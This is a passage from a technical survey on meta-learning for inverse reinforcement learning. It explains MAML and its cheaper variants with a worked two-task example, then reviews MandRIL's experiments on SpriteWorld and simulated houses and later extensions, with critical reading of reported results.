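The proof requires a fairly low discount factor. For example, if the dynamics preserve small differences between states and the policy's actions change as fast as the state does, γ must be below 0.5, so rewards more than a few steps ahead hardly count. The agent must also observe the reward and the rates at which the reward and dynamics change with the context. This assumption is reasonable in a physics simulation with a known formula for friction, but IRL is meant for problems where the reward is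 unknown.

A learned mapping f_W(c) could supply part of what is missing, because a neural network is differentiable with respect to its input. The extrapolation would be only as good as the learned slope, and it would fail near an abrupt threshold such as the age rule in the sepsis simulator, where the true reward jumps and has no slope.

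## How MAML learns a starting point for fast adaptation

Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the method that Belogolovsky and colleagues cited in their proposal, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). They had published guided cost learning a year earlier. They wanted a network that could learn a new task from a handful of examples by ordinary gradient descent. MAML adds no parameters and works with any network trainable by gradient descent. It changes only the parameter values from which training on the new task begins.

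Before MAML, programmers already commonly trained a network on the data from all earlier tasks together, then fine-tuned it on a new task. This didn't guarantee that the old parameters were a good starting point. MAML makes a good starting point more likely by optimising the initial parameters for how well the network performs after fine-tuning.

### The inner step and the outer objective

Let θ be the list of the network's parameters and L_i the loss on task i. For a reward network, L_i could measure how improbable the demonstrations for task i are under the current reward. The inner loop adapts the parameters to the task with a gradient step of size α:

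θ_i′ = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

The outer loop looks for the θ that gives the lowest total loss after this step:

minimise over θ: Σ_i L_i(θ_i′)

Training repeats five operations:

1. Draw a batch of training tasks.
2. For each task, draw a few examples and compute the gradient of the loss at θ.
3. Take one or more gradient steps from θ, which gives each task its own adapted parameters θ_i′.
4. Draw new examples from the same task and compute the loss at θ_i′.
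5. Add up these losses, differentiate the sum with respect to the original θ, and move θ a small step downhill.

For a new task after training, the program runs only the adaptation in steps 2 and 3.

The new examples in step 4 matter because a network can do well on the inner examples by memorising them. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) tested this using a simplified version of MAML on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Accuracy fell when the outer loss reused data from the inner steps, and changing the outer step size did not fix this. In IRL, each training task therefore needs separate demonstrations for the inner and outer loops, while a new task needs them only for the inner loop.

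Step 5 is the unusual part, because θ affects the outer loss through the inner gradient step. By the chain rule, the outer gradient for one task is

(I − αH_i) ∇L_i(θ_i′)

where I is the identity matrix and H_i is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the inner loss at θ. The factor I − αH_i describes how much of a small shift in the starting point is left after the inner step. For a network with a million parameters, H_i has a trillion entries. The program never writes them out, since an extra backward pass through the network gives the product of H_i and a vector directly.

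Finn and colleagues first tried the method on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and the network had to reproduce the curve from a few points. With five points and one gradient step, the MAML network had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 2.41 for a network trained on all the waves together. After ten steps, the errors were 0.35 and 2.19. The jointly trained network had received contradictory answers for every input and learned something close to their average. Finn and colleagues also trained 500 separate networks on 500 waves and averaged their parameters, but fine-tuning from that average worked even worse, which suggests that a good starting point is not simply an average of the solutions to the training tasks.

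### An example with two tasks

A model with a single parameter θ shows where the difference comes from. Suppose two tasks each have the loss ½a(θ − t)². The loss is lowest at θ = t, and the curvature a determines how steeply it rises on either side. One task has a = 1 and t = 0, and the other has a = 4 and t = 1. The inner step size is 0.2.

The gradient is a(θ − t), so one step removes a fraction 0.2a of the distance to the best value. This is 20 percent for the task with a = 1 (the slow task) and 80 percent for the task with a = 4 (the fast task).

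Joint training minimises the total loss without accounting for adaptation. Setting θ + 4(θ − 1) to zero gives θ = 0.8, close to the fast task's optimum, because the same error raises the steeper loss more.

Full MAML minimises the loss after one step. The remaining distances are 0.8θ and 0.2(θ − 1), so the losses are 0.32θ² and 0.08(θ − 1)². Their sum is lowest at θ = 0.2.

First-order MAML omits the factor I − αH_i, which in this example is 0.8 for the slow task and 0.2 for the fast one. It adds the two tasks' gradients at the adapted parameters, giving 0.8θ + 0.8(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.5.

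| Method | Starting point | Total loss before adapting | Slow task after one step | Fast task after one step | Total after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Full MAML | 0.2 | 1.300 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

Full MAML starts nearer the slow task's optimum because a single step covers most of the distance to the fast task's optimum wherever it starts. If the fast task had a curvature of 5, one step would land exactly on its optimum, so that task would have no effect on the starting point, and MAML would place it at 0.

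Before adaptation, full MAML has the highest loss of the three, more than three times that of joint training. A MAML starting point can therefore be a poor reward model for a new patient with no decisions to adapt to yet.

### Cheaper variants

The factor I − αH_i makes MAML computationally demanding. Each inner step adds another such factor, and the program has to keep every intermediate set of parameters in memory to compute these factors.

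First-order MAML treats the factor as the identity. Unlike joint training, it still evaluates the gradient at the adapted parameters. Finn and colleagues found that it ran about 33 percent faster than full MAML and did almost as well on Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs. They suggested that this is because common networks are nearly linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are close to zero. The approximation reduced accuracy more when a network had to tell 20 Omniglot characters apart from one example of each, reaching 89.4 percent against 95.8 percent for full MAML.

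Nichol and colleagues introduced Reptile, an even simpler method that takes several gradient steps on one task, then moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. It needs no second derivatives and no separate data for an outer loss. With one inner step, Reptile is the same as joint training and would learn a starting point of 0.8 in the two-task example. With two steps it would learn 0.73, and with very many it would learn 0.5, halfway between the two optima.

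To explain why this works, Nichol and colleagues approximated the updates for small step sizes. In all three methods, the update combines two terms. The first moves the parameters towards the joint training solution. The second moves them towards values where different batches from the same task have similar gradients, so that a step on one batch also improves performance on the others. With two batches and an inner step size of α, the weight of the second term relative to the first is 2α in full MAML, α in first-order MAML and α/2 in Reptile.

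Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, kept the second derivatives but removed the need to remember the path. Their implicit MAML replaces the fixed number of inner steps with a complete optimisation problem:

minimise over φ: L_i(φ) + (λ/2) ‖φ − θ‖²

The second term keeps the adapted parameters φ close to the starting point θ, and λ sets how strongly. At the solution, the derivative of φ with respect to θ is the inverse of I + H_i/λ, where H_i is now the Hessian at the solution. This derivative depends only on where the inner optimisation ends, so any optimiser can be used to get there. In the two-task example with λ = 1, the inner solution leaves half of the original distance to the optimum on the slow task and a fifth on the fast one, and the best starting point is 0.39.

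Implicit MAML solves the inner problem approximately and uses an iterative method to avoid inverting a huge matrix. Its memory use did not grow with the number of inner steps, whereas ordinary MAML filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 steps.

Rajeswaran and colleagues collected the following accuracies, all with one labelled example per class:

| Variant | What it drops | 20 Omniglot characters | 5 Mini-ImageNet classes |
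|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAML | nothing | 95.8% | 48.7% |
| First-order MAML | second derivatives | 89.4% | 48.1% |
| Reptile | second derivatives and separate outer data | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| Implicit MAML, with a second-order inner optimiser | the record of the inner path | 96.2% | 49.3% |

The Mini-ImageNet differences are too small to rank the methods, since the margin of error for MAML alone is 1.8 points. Reptile's accuracy fell to 47.1 percent when the network classified the test images one at a time instead of all together.

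Rajeswaran and colleagues suggested that the inner loop could in principle be a reinforcement learning algorithm or an adversarial game. Both would be useful for IRL, but their experiments covered only regression and image classification.

### Adapting a policy

Finn and colleagues also applied MAML to reinforcement learning, where the network is a policy and the loss is the negative expected reward.

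The dynamics are unknown, so the program cannot differentiate the expected reward directly. It uses a policy gradient instead, which raises the probability of actions that led to high reward in sampled trajectories. In the inner loop, the agent collects trajectories with the starting policy and takes a policy gradient step. It then collects new trajectories with the adapted policy, and the outer loop uses these to improve the starting policy.

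In a navigation task, a point had to reach an unknown position in a square. In a locomotion task, the simulated Half-Cheetah had to run either forwards or backwards, and it could tell which only from the reward. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with a version that adapts a few extra network inputs, called a context vector, and leaves the other parameters fixed. The table gives the return (the total reward per episode), averaged.

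| Task and method | Before adapting | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, MAML | −40.41 | −11.68 | −3.33 | −3.23 |
| Navigation, context vector | −42.42 | −13.90 | −5.17 | −3.18 |
| Half-Cheetah, MAML | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |
| Half-Cheetah, context vector | −40.49 | −44.08 | −38.27 | −42.50 |

After one gradient step, a Half-Cheetah that had not run successfully in either direction ran in the correct direction. Finding a context vector by gradient descent worked for navigation but not for running. This failure is not evidence against methods that infer the context with a trained encoder.

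A single gradient step still takes a lot of experience. Each step on the Half-Cheetah took 20 trajectories of 200 time steps, or 4,000 in total. Meta-training used batches of 40 tasks for up to 500 rounds, with trajectories collected before and after adaptation. At 20 trajectories each time, 500 rounds take about 160 million time steps, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

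The gradients are also noisy because the policy chooses its actions at random, the environment may respond at random, and a good outcome raises the probability of every action before it, including the useless ones. This noise affects the outer gradient twice, because MAML estimates that gradient from sampled trajectories of a policy that is itself the result of a noisy gradient step.

Old trajectories cannot simply be reused for the next step, because they come from the previous policy and the policy gradient requires samples from the current one. In the sine wave task, by contrast, the network used the same five points for all ten steps. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) describes the repeated collection of trajectories as a particular difficulty in stochastic environments. The paper proposes computing the parameter changes from a description of the task in words, so that adaptation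 would require no trajectories. Like contextual IRL, this approach depends on a description that contains the relevant facts.

### A prior, reusable features or ordinary pretraining

Researchers disagree about why MAML works, and the answer affects what it could add to IRL.

In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) interpreted the starting point as a prior, a belief about the parameters before seeing data from the new task. A few gradient steps move the parameters towards values that fit the data but stop before fitting them fully, much as a Bayesian estimate balances data against a prior. For linear regression with squared error, they showed that both methods give the same estimate. In that case, the prior is a normal distribution centred on the starting point θ, and its spread depends on the step size, the number of steps and the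 task's own data.

The same is true in the two-task example, where one step on the slow task gives the same answer as a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one step on the fast task corresponds to a standard deviation of 1. MAML's implied prior therefore varies by task and is narrower where the loss is flatter. For neural networks, Grant and colleagues claimed only that early stopping acts as an implicit prior, and nobody has written down the form of that prior.

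A prior helps with the ambiguity of rewards only in some cases. In the earlier choice between A and B, the gradient raised one reward and lowered the other by the same amount, so their average never changed. The outer loss doesn't depend on the average either, so if the two rewards are themselves the parameters, MAML leaves the average at its random initial value. However, the starting point can supply a plausible reward for states that appear in other tasks' demonstrations but not in the new task's.

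In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu et al. (2019) tested how much the inner loop changes the network. They trained image classifiers with MAML, then froze all layers except the last while adapting to new tasks. Accuracy on Mini-ImageNet fell only from 46.9 to 46.3 percent with one example per class, and from 63.1 to 61.0 percent with five. Most of the network was already producing useful features, and adaptation mainly changed how the last layer combined them.

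They then built a variant called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the last layer, both during and after training. It was 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and 4.1 times as fast at inference. ANIL roughly matched MAML on images, and its average return on the Half-Cheetah direction task was 363, compared with 170 for their MAML run. Finn and colleagues had reported 293 for MAML after one step, so the gap may partly reflect a weak baseline.

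For IRL, the result suggests a simple form of meta-learning. If a reward network ends in a linear layer and only that layer adapts, each task's reward is w · φ(s), the form Abbeel and Ng used, except that the network learns the features φ from the training tasks. Such a system could represent a reward that is non-linear in the original state, while adapting to each task stays as simple as linear IRL. It would fail on a task that needs a feature the training tasks never required.

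There is some evidence for that limitation. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, an opposite variant that freezes the last layer and adapts the rest, outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks come from a different dataset. Reusing features seems to be enough for familiar kinds of tasks but less suitable for unfamiliar ones.

If MAML mostly learns features, ordinary pretraining might do the same job with less computation. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared pretraining with meta-reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robot tasks. Their baseline trained one policy on all the training tasks, then fine-tuned it on each new task. It beat Reptile on unseen levels of the game Coinrun. On robot tasks with no demonstrations, it matched Reptile and did much better than PEARL, a method that infers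 a hidden task variable. They concluded that pretraining with fine-tuning equals or beats meta-reinforcement learning when the test tasks are really different from the training tasks.

The comparison is only limited evidence against MAML. Mandi and colleagues used Reptile to represent gradient-based methods, although Nichol and colleagues had reported negative results with it in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on Coinrun also took 2 million time steps per level, 500 times as many as one MAML gradient step used on Half-Cheetah. With that much data, a starting point designed for adaptation in a few gradient steps loses much of its advantage.

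The most important difference is in the tasks. Mandi and colleagues assumed that an agent could always tell its task from a single observation, as a player can tell Breakout from Pong. A single policy can then learn all the tasks without conflict. But with the sine waves and the Half-Cheetah, the same input requires different outputs in different tasks, and joint training averages those outputs. Finn and colleagues found that pretraining on their locomotion tasks was sometimes worse than starting from random parameters.

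The same conflict arises in few-shot image classification, where an output that means "dog" in one task may mean "airplane" in the next. Raghu and colleagues trained a network jointly on such tasks, and its features gave 26.5 percent accuracy, compared with 32.9 percent for features from a network with random parameters and 48.4 percent for features from MAML training.

MAML is most useful for IRL when demonstrators have different preferences and the system cannot observe what distinguishes them. Two drivers who face the same traffic but have different priorities give contradictory demonstrations, so a jointly trained reward would blend their preferences. If the system can observe what distinguishes the drivers, it can take that as an input and train on everyone jointly, as contextual IRL does.

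### Gradient steps against in-context adaptation

The main alternatives to MAML in reinforcement learning keep the policy network's trained parameters fixed during adaptation. The network infers what the task requires from the agent's recent states, actions and rewards, which it receives as input. RL², from 2016, does this with a recurrent network, and later systems use transformers. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) calls these methods context-based and notes that MAML-style methods require a lot of computation.

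Recent comparisons have mostly used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In its ML10 benchmark, an agent trains on ten kinds of task, such as opening a door, and is then tested on five new ones. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, reported that MAML succeeded in 21.0 percent of attempts on training tasks and 13.2 percent on new ones. It closed doors 42 percent of the time after learning to open them, but never succeeded in pulling a lever. On some tasks, a second or third gradient step made the policy worse. The study was small and used short episodes, so its figures may understate what MAML can do.

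McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, ran a more careful comparison with ten random seeds. They found that researchers had been comparing results from two incompatible versions of the benchmark's rewards. Under the newer rewards, MAML and RL² showed no statistically significant difference on the new tasks in ML10 and the larger ML45 (45 training tasks). As of 2025, processing the history with a recurrent network had no clear advantage over gradient steps on this benchmark.

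Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report in *METTA* that their newer system reached success rates above 50 percent on the new tasks, up to about 40 percentage points higher than the other methods, which included MAML, RL² and several transformer agents. They ran the older methods with default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

METTA resembles both MAML and in-context agents. Its policy reads the agent's history through a memory, which is a small neural network updated by gradient steps as the agent acts. The memory starts each episode from learned initial values, and the outer training loop differentiates through its updates, so METTA has MAML's two-loop structure. The inner loss measures how well the memory reconstructs one encoding of the agent's experience from another, so the inner step needs no policy gradient.

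When Najar and colleagues switched off these gradient steps, performance on ML10 barely changed, so the steps do not explain the lead there. Performance did drop sharply in a maze where the agent had to search for a hidden goal, and in a pushing task with a hidden target. In ML10, the agent can see the goal position and mainly has to recognise the kind of task. The gradient steps appear to help when the agent must gather evidence about something it cannot observe.

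All these agents receive rewards while they adapt. An IRL system instead gets demonstrations, which show good behaviour from the start, so it doesn't have to search for informative experience. The results are therefore weak evidence about which form of adaptation is better for learning a reward.

### What MAML leaves to the IRL method

MAML works with any reward model that has a suitable derivative, so the reward can be non-linear in the state, the context or both. MAML can also learn a new task from only a few demonstrations, but it first needs demonstrations for many related training tasks.

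The loss must also suit full MAML, which uses second derivatives. In the linear version of contextual IRL, the loss is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero except at the corners, where they do not exist, so full MAML would give the same update as first-order MAML almost everywhere. Maximum entropy IRL has a smooth loss, which makes it possible to differentiate through an adaptation step.

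MAML does not make an MDP easier to solve. In contextual IRL, a single adaptation step doubles the planning work, and each further step requires another optimal policy per training task. With five inner steps, a batch of 32 patients in the sepsis study would require solving 192 MDPs for one update, rather than the 32 needed without adaptation. First-order MAML and Reptile compute fewer derivatives, but they still require a new policy for every inner step. In continuous environments, or with unknown dynamics, MAML cannot compute a gradient until another method replaces the exact planner.

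## MAML applied to maximum entropy IRL: rewards learned from images

In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Xu, Ratner and colleagues combined MAML with maximum entropy IRL. Their method, MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), learns a neural-network reward from images. Finn and Levine, who co-developed MAML, also worked on the paper. The final version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, added an experiment in simulated houses.

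A flexible reward network trained on only one or two demonstrations needs some restriction on the rewards it can learn. Earlier IRL methods used hand-chosen features for this, but Xu and colleagues wanted to learn the restriction from related tasks. For example, a household robot may have a different destination in each task, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. They describe the learned starting point as a prior over intentions.

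### One meta-training iteration

Let r_θ be the reward network with parameters θ. One iteration has six operations:

1. Draw a batch of training tasks, and split each task's demonstrations into an inner set and a held-out set.
2. Solve each task's MDP for the current reward r_θ. The solution is a soft-optimal policy, one that spreads its choices as the maximum entropy model requires.
3. Compute how often this policy is expected to visit each state, and count how often the expert visits it in the inner demonstrations.
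4. Subtract the expert's visits from the policy's, backpropagate the difference through the network, and take a gradient step. This gives the task its own parameters φ.
5. Solve the MDP again for the adapted reward r_φ, and compare the new policy's visits with those in the held-out demonstrations.
6. Backpropagate this difference through the adapted network and through the step from θ to φ, then move θ downhill.

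For the house experiment, Xu and colleagues tried three and five inner steps, which require solving four and six MDPs per task, respectively. Adapting to a new task after training repeats only steps 2 to 4, but still requires a planner and the new environment's dynamics.

The visit counts in steps 3 and 5 are approximate, because Xu and colleagues used the dynamic programming method of Ziebart and colleagues. An error in these counts affects both of MandRIL's loops. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) reviewed the existing implementations of maximum entropy IRL and found that they all approximate the counts. Their exact algorithm recovered better rewards, and its running time grows only linearly with the length of the longest demonstration.

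If the true reward is known during meta-training, the program can compute the expert's visits from the expert's policy, which can be more accurate than counting them in a few demonstrations. In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues stored the optimal policy and its visits for 1,000 training tasks, so demonstrations were scarce only for new tasks. A system trained on human demonstrations would not have this advantage.

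### How visits respond to a change in reward

Step 6 needs the second derivatives of the inner loss. Write v_θ for the list of the policy's expected visits and v_D for the expert's. The gradient in step 4 is then

∇L(θ) = J (v_θ − v_D)

where J is the table of derivatives of every state's reward with respect to every network parameter. Both J and v_θ depend on θ, so differentiating again gives two terms:

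H = (second derivatives of the rewards, weighted by v_θ − v_D) + J C Jᵀ

The first term comes from the curvature of the reward network. The second term arises because changing the reward changes the policy, which then visits different states. The entry of C in row i and column j is the change in expected visits to state i per unit of reward added to state j.

In the earlier choice between A and B, the two rewards are the parameters themselves, so the first term is zero. Both rewards start at 0, so the policy picks each option half the time. Adding a small amount of reward to A raises A's probability by 0.25 times that amount and lowers B's equally. The matrix C therefore has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere.

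Suppose the expert picks A in 75 percent of the inner demonstrations and 70 percent of the held-out ones. An inner step of size one raises the policy's probability of A to about 0.622. Subtracting the held-out frequencies from the policy's probabilities gives about −0.078 for A and +0.078 for B. First-order MAML would use these differences as the outer gradient. Full MAML multiplies them by I − C, which halves them to about −0.039 and +0.039, because the inner step cancels half of any small change in the starting rewards.

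Xu and colleagues write C as a diagonal matrix. In the example, this gives an outer gradient of −0.058 for A, between the first-order and the full result. A diagonal matrix would be correct only if extra reward in one state changed visits to that state alone, which is usually false in navigation. An agent attracted by a reward in the kitchen also visits the hallway to the kitchen more often and the bedroom less often.

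Appendix E of the paper contains both versions. Xu and colleagues first differentiate each state's visits with respect to that state's own reward, which produces the diagonal matrix. They then take the trajectory model p(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z, differentiate the expected visits in full, and obtain

C = E(v vᵀ) − E(v) E(v)ᵀ

where v lists the visits in a single trajectory. This is the covariance of the visits. It is positive for two states on the same popular route and negative for states on competing routes. A grid of 400 cells has 160,000 such entries, of which the diagonal keeps 400.

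The covariance is the correct derivative for this trajectory model, which is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. Code that implements the diagonal formula would approximate that derivative, but automatic differentiation through the whole visit calculation would include the off-diagonal entries. The approximation affects only how meta-training updates the initial parameters, because adapting to a new task uses first derivatives.

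### SpriteWorld: a reward from pixels

Xu and colleagues built SpriteWorld, a navigation test with graphics from the strategy game StarCraft. The agent has 15 steps on a 20 by 20 grid and can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells at each step. Three sprites, small pictures of buildings or characters, stand on randomly generated terrain. One is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The expert's cost is 1 for a dirt cell, 2 for grass and 8 for an obstacle.

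Choosing three sprites from 100 gives 161,700 possible tasks, or three times as many if each choice of goal counts separately. Nothing in the image marks the goal, so the agent has to infer it from the demonstrations.

The reward network takes an 80 by 80 pixel colour image and outputs a reward for every cell. It is fully convolutional, so it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. The layer sizes imply about 680,000 weights, and each cell's reward depends on a patch about 30 pixels wide. A sprite therefore gets a similar reward wherever it appears, as long as its surroundings look similar.

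For each of 32 new tasks, the program adapted the reward to demonstrations on one map, then planned with it on a second map where the same three sprites stood in different positions. A network that had only memorised the demonstrated route would fail on the second map. Xu and colleagues measured the value the agent lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one.

MandRIL worked well with fewer than ten demonstrations and lost about as little value on the rearranged maps as on the original ones. The other methods fitted the original maps but did badly on the rearranged ones until they had at least ten demonstrations. The best of them, training the same network from random parameters, caught up with MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations, so meta-learning reduced the number of demonstrations the network needed but did not improve the reward once they were plentiful.

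MandRIL also beat the other methods on sprites that were absent from meta-training, with only slightly more error than on familiar ones. This evidence is weaker because Xu and colleagues drew the new sprites from a set of five, which allows only ten combinations of three.

### The baselines that failed

Two of the comparison methods adapt without gradient steps. The demonstration-conditioned model receives a map of the demonstrated visits as an extra image channel. The recurrent meta-learner processes the demonstrator's positions in sequence and produces a similar channel. Both can in principle learn any rule for turning demonstrations into rewards, including the IRL update.

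In practice, both overfitted. The recurrent model lost more than 60 units of value on the rearranged maps. For comparison, stepping on an obstacle instead of dirt lowers the reward by 7. A likely reason is that these models receive the demonstrated positions as input and can learn to assign reward to the positions themselves. MandRIL's network takes only the image as input, so demonstrations can affect its output only by changing how it scores visual patterns.

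This is weak evidence against context-conditioned models in general. Xu and colleagues had to adapt both baselines to IRL themselves because they knew of no earlier work on the problem, and they left a thorough comparison of meta-learning methods to future work.

The third comparison was ordinary pretraining on all the training tasks, followed by fine-tuning. This worked worse than starting from random parameters, while pretraining on a single task made no difference. The tasks conflict, as the sine waves did in the original MAML experiments. A sprite is the goal in about a third of the tasks where it appears and an obstacle in the rest, so a jointly trained network learns to treat every sprite as something to avoid. It then has to unlearn this for each new task's goal.

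MandRIL improved with more adaptation steps at test time, up to 20, but Atamuradov found that on Meta-World a second or third step sometimes made a MAML policy worse. Part of the difference may be that MandRIL computes state visits with a planner, which avoids the noise of a policy gradient. With 400 states, the extra planning takes little compute.

### Five demonstrations in a house

The second experiment used simulated houses from *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019), which studied learning rewards from written commands such as "go to the cup". There are 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts with 14 kinds of object. They comprise 697 navigation tasks, where the agent has to reach a room or an object, and 716 pick-and-place tasks, where it has to carry an object to another place. The agent can step forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down the object.

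Xu and colleagues trained on 1,004 of these tasks and tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in unseen houses. The reward network adapted to each test task using five demonstrations. In the original tasks, the agent always started from the same position and could succeed by memorising a demonstration, so Xu and colleagues started each episode with 30 random steps. This change implies that the agent adapted and was tested in the same house, so the experiment was less demanding than SpriteWorld in that respect.

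These are the success rates for pick-and-place:

| Method | New tasks, familiar houses | Unseen houses |
|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 56.3% |
| Maximum entropy IRL from scratch | 42.4% | 48.1% |
| Pretraining on all tasks, then fine-tuning | 37.3% | 38.3% |
| DAgger | 1.0% | 7.4% |

DAgger is an imitation method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches. It copies actions without learning a reward. It fails almost completely here, which shows how little an agent without a planner can learn from five examples.

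MandRIL outperforms learning from scratch by 9.9 points in familiar houses and 8.2 in unseen ones. If about half of the test tasks are pick-and-place, these gaps amount to roughly 12 and 7 tasks, averaged over three random seeds. MandRIL and the two other IRL methods all scored higher in unseen houses. The tasks there were probably easier, so the higher scores do not mean that the rewards generalize better to new houses.

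MandRIL succeeded in 90.7 percent of new navigation tasks in familiar houses and 91.0 percent in unseen ones, only slightly better than learning from scratch. Without meta-learning, five demonstrations were almost enough when the task was to reach one place. Pick-and-place has two stages, and the reward has to change once the agent holds the object.

The paper also reports totals over both task types, but MandRIL's do not fit the other figures. For familiar houses, DAgger's total is consistent with 45 percent of the tasks being pick-and-place, while MandRIL's would require 35 percent. For unseen houses, the shares are 46 percent for DAgger and 24 percent for MandRIL. With DAgger's shares, MandRIL's totals would be about 73 percent for familiar houses and 75 percent for unseen ones, instead of the reported 77.3 and 82.6 percent. The separate rates for each task type are therefore safer to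 use.

In the house experiments, the network received four small pictures at each position, with every pixel already labelled as one of 61 classes, such as "cup" or "bed". It had to learn which objects mattered for the task, but not how to recognise them. Only SpriteWorld provides evidence of learning from raw colours.

### A large image and a small MDP

MandRIL is not restricted to linear rewards. This matters for images because a weighted sum of 19,200 colour values cannot recognise a sprite that appears in different positions and poses. Wulfmeier and colleagues had already used a neural network to represent the reward in maximum entropy IRL in 2015. Xu and colleagues added a way to learn such a reward from a few demonstrations.

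Although SpriteWorld's images come from an enormous space, the planner still works on only 400 cells with known moves. Yu and colleagues therefore described the method as limited to tabular MDPs, which are small enough to list every state in a table. This limit comes from the underlying algorithm. Gleave and Habryka (2018) noted in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original maximum causal entropy method handles only discrete state spaces.

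The need to keep this table small shaped the design of the house tasks. Each state combines the agent's position, the direction it faces and the status of the object. Each task has only one movable object, which can be in either of two locations or carried by the agent, so it triples the number of states. A house with 300 positions and four directions would have 3,600 states, and each additional movable object would multiply the number again.

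At this size, Fu and colleagues found that their program spent more time evaluating the reward network in every state than planning. Storing the results for repeated images made the evaluation 10 to 100 times faster, since the view of a living room is the same whether the cup is in the kitchen or the bathroom. But they estimated that planning time grows with the cube of the number of states, so planning with ten times as many states would take about a thousand times as long, and storing results would not reduce that time.

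Their own method needs known dynamics only during training. It takes a command as input and outputs a reward for a new house without adaptation, so an agent could use that reward to explore an unmapped house by trial and error. MandRIL also needs the dynamics of the new house, because each adaptation step has to compute a policy and compare its visits with the expert's. After adaptation, an agent could also use MandRIL's reward to explore by trial and error.

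Whether such an agent would succeed is less certain. Fu and colleagues tested their rewards with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from experience and does not know the dynamics. They ran the same test on a network trained directly on the true rewards. In unseen houses, the success rates were:

| Reward network | Exact planner | DQN with hints | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
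| Learned from commands and demonstrations | 36.4% | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| Trained on the true rewards | 65.7% | 57.5% | 9.2% |

DQN alone almost always failed with either network because random exploration rarely reaches the goal. The hints were extra rewards computed from the optimal value function, which requires known dynamics. With them, the network trained on the true rewards recovered most of its performance, but the IRL network did not.

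Fu and colleagues suggested that rewards learned by IRL contain small errors throughout the house. An exact planner can ignore them because it accounts for the large reward at the goal from the start. An agent that has not yet found the goal follows the errors instead. MandRIL also trains its rewards with an exact planner and the same kind of loss, so they may have the same weakness.

Sampling during training also caused trouble. An adversarial method that used DQN for its policy solved none of the pick-and-place tasks it trained on, while a closely related method with an exact planner solved 59.4 percent. The two differ in other details, but the large gap suggests that replacing MandRIL's planner with trial-and-error learning would take more than a small code change.

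### Extensions since 2019

Xu and colleagues left unknown dynamics to future work. Later researchers have kept the learned prior over rewards but changed how the system uses it or what training requires.

*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses meta-learning to infer a reward while the expert is still acting. The method, MERIT-IRL, learns a reward prior from 50 related tasks, then updates the reward after each new step of a single expert trajectory. A regularization term keeps the updated reward close to the prior. In a test where the agent had to move at a target speed, MERIT-IRL performed about as well as the expert after seeing 400 of the 1,000 steps, compared with more than 900 without the prior. With a naive update rule, it failed even after the full trajectory, with or without the prior.

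Besides demonstrations, meta-IRL needs access to the training environments, because the program has to plan or act in every training task. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) gives the example of cleaning robots. Recordings from many homes may exist, but the furniture arrangements are hard to recreate for a robot to practise in. The paper's method does not use meta-learning and needs only the recordings, a few demonstrations of the new task and practice in the new environment.

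Its reward has two parts. A classifier, trained on demonstrations of all tasks, predicts whether a step looks like expert behaviour for the task in a given demonstration. A second network estimates how many steps the agent is from the nearest state an expert would visit, and the agent gets extra reward for reducing this distance. On maze, block-stacking and robot-arm tasks, the method succeeded in 81.2 percent of attempts on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best competing method for each task. However, it trains for only one target task at a time, whereas a meta-learned starting point can be used for many.

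Most researchers who wanted to avoid assuming known dynamics replaced gradient steps with context-based methods. Yu and colleagues applied these methods to continuous control, as did Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel in *SMILe*. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* also assumes no access to the transition probabilities. *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, however, kept the gradient steps.

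## Meta-learning rewards in continuous environments with adversarial IRL

Gleave and Habryka had already tried meta-learning with gradient steps but no planner in 2018, the year the first version of MandRIL appeared. In *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they applied Reptile to adversarial IRL, so their method needs neither a finite list of states nor known dynamics. The paper's simpler method for small environments worked much better.

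### Penalising rewards that stray from the average

The simpler method learns the rewards for several tasks together. Each task i has its own reward weights θ_i, and the program assumes that most tasks' weights lie close to the average θ̄. For each task it maximises

Σ log P(demonstration) − (λ/2) ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

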